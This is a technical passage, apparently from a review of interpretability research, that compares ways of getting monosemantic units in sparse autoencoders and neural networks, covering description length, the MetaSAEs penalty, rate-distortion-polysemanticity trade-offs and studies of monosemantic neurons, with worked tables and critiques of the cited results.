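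Description length also helps to decide whether two features need a third unit for their combination. Suppose A and B are on/off features. One autoencoder has a unit for each. The other has three units, for A alone, B alone, and both together. For each code, the table adds up the entropies of its units:

| How often the features occur | Active units, two-unit code | Active units, three-unit code | Bits, two-unit code | Bits, three-unit code |
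|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 10% of inputs, independently | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Each on 10% of inputs, together on 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

A sparsity penalty always favours the three-unit code because it has fewer active units on average. Minimising description length favours separate units for A and B when the features are independent, but the combined unit when they usually occur together. It therefore prevents some needless splitting but does not always select one unit per feature.

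A short description can still be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand each unit without considering the others. A decoder meets this requirement if each unit contributes its own direction to a sum. They also propose hierarchies in which a "bird" unit can be active only if an "animal" unit is. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird, coding the bird unit only when the animal unit is active takes 0.88 bits, compared with 0.90 for separate units for birds and for other animals. The hierarchy gives a slightly shorter description, but the separate units would incur a lower sparsity penalty because fewer of them are active at once.

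### Penalising directions that are easy to rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changes the training loss. His method trains a second, smaller sparse autoencoder to rebuild the decoder directions of the first. If $w_i$ is the direction of unit $i$ and $\hat w_i$ is the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, the main autoencoder pays a penalty of

$$\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i-\hat w_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

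where $n$ is its number of units. The penalty is largest when a few shared directions are enough to rebuild a unit's direction. In an earlier example that Levinson cites, a unit for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

The two autoencoders train in alternation, much as units and predictors do in predictability minimisation. However, predictability minimisation concerns which units are active together, while Levinson's penalty concerns the geometry of the decoder directions. Two units can have unrelated directions and still fire on the same tokens. Levinson's penalty is also not an information penalty, because it contains no entropy, mutual information or code length.

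Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 units in the main autoencoder and 1,800 in the smaller one. He measured dependence by the average absolute correlation between the on/off states of two units. A language model also wrote a description of each unit, and the score depended on how well it could distinguish real examples of the unit's activity from altered ones. He tried nine combinations of settings and chose $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ mainly because they gave the lowest correlation:

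| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between units | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Automated explanation score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in GPT-2's loss when it uses the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The increase in explanation score was statistically significant, but only 51.6% of matched units scored higher with the penalty. A control with the smaller autoencoder but a penalty weight of zero showed no systematic change, which suggests that the penalty rather than the two-part set-up produced the differences.

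Other results make the effect on dependence look smaller. Levinson trained four more ordinary autoencoders, whose correlations averaged about 0.00215 and varied little. The penalised autoencoder's correlation was only about 2% lower than that average. His results also contradict his claim that the effect grows steadily with the penalty weight. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, the correlation was 3.8% lower with a weight of 0.1 and 7.5% lower with 0.3, but 2.8% higher with 1.0.

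In the examples that Levinson inspected, the penalty separated different uses of a word. One unit in the ordinary autoencoder responded to "too" meaning both "excessively" and "also", while the penalised autoencoder had a unit for each meaning. Yet the two new units had lower explanation scores (0.681 and 0.174) than the original (0.727). If the separation makes the units easier to understand, the automated score does not reflect that here.

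Levinson also tried the penalty on Gemma 2 9B, a larger language model from Google. The same settings raised the explanation score by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 units, but no other settings gave a clear improvement. He describes these results as directional because the autoencoders had not finished training.

### Why readable units can cost performance

Giving each feature its own unit may reduce performance even if training works perfectly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe polysemanticity as a way for a model to represent more features than it has neurons. Sharing neurons works best when features rarely occur together.

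For example, suppose a layer has two on/off units but the task depends on three features, A, B and C. The layer could give A and B their own units and ignore C. Or it could share:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | off | off |
| A | on | off |
| B | off | on |
| C | on | on |

Unit 1 is now polysemantic, because it responds to A and to C. A later layer can still tell the three features apart as long as only one occurs at a time. If A and B occur together, both units turn on and the later layer mistakes the pair for C. The average number of features that it gets wrong on each input depends on how common such overlaps are:

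| How often the features occur | A and B have their own units | Shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Each on 10% of inputs, never together | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each on 10% of inputs, independently | 0.10 | 0.047 |
| Each on 30% of inputs, independently | 0.30 | 0.369 |

Sharing a unit is much better than ignoring C when features are rare, but worse when they are common, because the features are then confused too often. A penalty that forced each unit to represent one feature would therefore do the most harm when there are many rare features and few units. In this example, it would do no harm if the layer had a third unit.

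The example treats every feature as equally important. The standard account of superposition, as this sharing is called, also predicts that a network will dedicate monosemantic neurons to its most important features, according to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026). Readable units may therefore be easiest to find for the features that matter most to the loss, while rare features remain mixed.

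### When the most efficient code merges concepts

Sparse autoencoders supply extra units, so one might expect them to remove the need for sharing. Mencattini and colleagues show that they can have a different reason to mix concepts. They describe each autoencoder by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active units, the distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error, and the polysemanticity is

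$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat v_i,v_\ell)\right)$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the direction of unit $i$, $v_\ell$ is the direction of a true concept, and $m$ is the number of units. A unit that matches one concept contributes 0. A unit that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Their most general theorem follows directly from the definitions. Requiring lower polysemanticity leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from, so the best remaining one cannot have a lower rate at the same distortion or a lower distortion at the same rate. The theorem holds without assumptions about the data, but the increase in rate or distortion may be zero.

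Mencattini and colleagues use a simplified model to show when the cost is positive. Every concept is either on or off, the concept directions are perpendicular, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are on. The autoencoder has no bias terms, and each unit reads and writes either one concept or a plain sum of several. In the monosemantic case, the encoder and decoder share the same weights, and they prove that this restriction does not change the best result. Under these assumptions, the distortion is the average number of concepts that the reconstruction omits or wrongly adds.

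Suppose A and B occur together on 20% of inputs, each occurs alone on 2%, and C occurs alone on 10%. Four possible codes compare as follows:

| What the units represent | Number of units | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| A and B together; C | 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| A; B; C | 3 | 0.54 | 0 |
| A and B together; A alone; B alone; C | 4 | 0.34 | 0 |

With two units, merging A and B gives a lower rate and lower distortion than the best monosemantic code. With a third unit, a monosemantic code can reconstruct everything, but that code has more active units on average. With a fourth, a code that merges A and B is just as accurate and has a lower rate. Extra units therefore don't remove the incentive to merge as long as training rewards having few active units.

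For monosemantic codes in this model, rate and distortion always add up to the average number of concepts present, which is 0.54 in the example. Leaving out a concept lowers the rate by its frequency and raises the distortion by the same amount. A merged unit can achieve a lower total because it represents two concepts at the rate needed for one.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that mixing helps when features rarely occur together, because the two kinds of unit mix features differently. In the earlier example, unit 1 turned on for A *or* C, so it caused confusion when the features overlapped. The merged unit turns on for A *and* B together, so it misses inputs where only one of them occurs. Ayonrinde and colleagues' description length is also shorter with the merged unit when A and B usually occur together, so compression alone doesn't guarantee monosemantic units.

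The merged unit is polysemantic by Mencattini and colleagues' definition, but it can still be easy to read. If A is "bride" and B is "wedding dress", a person could describe the unit as responding to a bride in a wedding dress. The unit becomes confusing when the concepts are unrelated and just happen to occur together in the training data.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions. They varied the number of active units from 1 to 8 and the weight of a penalty on polysemanticity from 0 to 100, with seven random seeds. Lower polysemanticity came with higher rate or distortion, as the theory predicts. The result suggests this trade-off doesn't depend on the concepts being perpendicular, since 20 directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions. They conclude that polysemanticity is partly a problem of the data. However,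 their quantitative results come from the simplified model, and they say these identify principles instead of giving exact predictions for real autoencoders.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers rely on substitute measures of polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine of these on existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder had a rate and distortion at least as low as the other's, and expected it to look at least as polysemantic. By automated explanation scores, it looked less polysemantic in 89% of pairs for one type of autoencoder and 99% for another. They conclude that such scores may be unreliable.

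That conclusion is stronger than their theorem supports, because the theorem compares only the best autoencoders within each limit on rate and distortion. One autoencoder can still have lower rate, distortion and polysemanticity than another without contradicting it. The audit would be decisive only if every autoencoder were the least polysemantic one possible for its rate and distortion. It is still a reason to want other evidence for the readability claims about CRATE and MetaSAEs, which rest largely on automated explanation scores.

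### Whether language models benefit from monosemantic neurons

Two groups have drawn opposite practical conclusions about monosemanticity in language models. In 2023, Wang and colleagues argued that large models do better with fewer monosemantic neurons, and reported better performance after inhibiting such neurons during training. Yan and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, arguing that this conclusion does not hold across models. They added a decorrelation penalty to encourage monosemanticity while training models on human preferences, and also reported better performance.

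These results can both be right because the two interventions are not opposites. Decorrelation doesn't determine the axes of a layer, as the experiments on classifiers showed, so a decorrelated layer can still consist of polysemantic neurons. Inhibiting strongly selective neurons might help for a reason unrelated to their meaning, for example by making a model rely less on a few units. In the selectivity experiment on image classifiers, lowering class selectivity often did little harm, but class selectivity is not the same as monosemanticity. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to apply both interventions to the same model and data and measure readability separately from both training terms.

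Monosemantic neurons can also appear in ordinary training without any penalty. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied this with synthetic data in which every input belonged to one of 25 Gaussian clusters. Each cluster had its own rule for computing the target from one direction of the input. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and never received the cluster labels.

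Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely towards one cluster's centre and predictive direction. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation, summed over the clusters, came from that cluster. The results depended strongly on the activation function:

| Activation function | Neurons that contributed to the output | Specialised, share of these | Monosemantic, share of specialised neurons |
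|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

About a tenth of the contributing neurons were both specialised and monosemantic with ReLU, compared with between 35% and 42% with the other three activation functions. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, essentially no neurons counted as specialised.

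In a related experiment with less regular clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues compared these networks with a method that learns one set of important directions for all the data. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks outperformed the method as the number of clusters grew. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, specialisation lets a network learn from far fewer examples than such methods need. Readable neurons can therefore be part of an efficient solution when a task divides into separate local problems.

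The conditions were unusually favourable, however. Every input belonged to exactly one cluster, and the layer had 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, so there was little pressure for clusters to share neurons. Words in a text evoke many concepts at once, and a language model may have far more features than neurons. The experiment also defines monosemanticity by clusters the researchers created, not by concepts a person would recognise.

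DUNE, a method from 2026, splits neurons after training instead of penalising them during it. In the example with three features, unit 1 could become two units, one that responds to A and one that responds to C, each with a copy of the original outgoing weights. If exactly one of them turned on whenever the original would have, the network's output would stay the same, so the split would add units without worsening the task loss. But in the shared code unit 1 is on for both A and C, and only the state of unit 2 distinguishes them, so a method that used unit 1 alone could not separate the two features.
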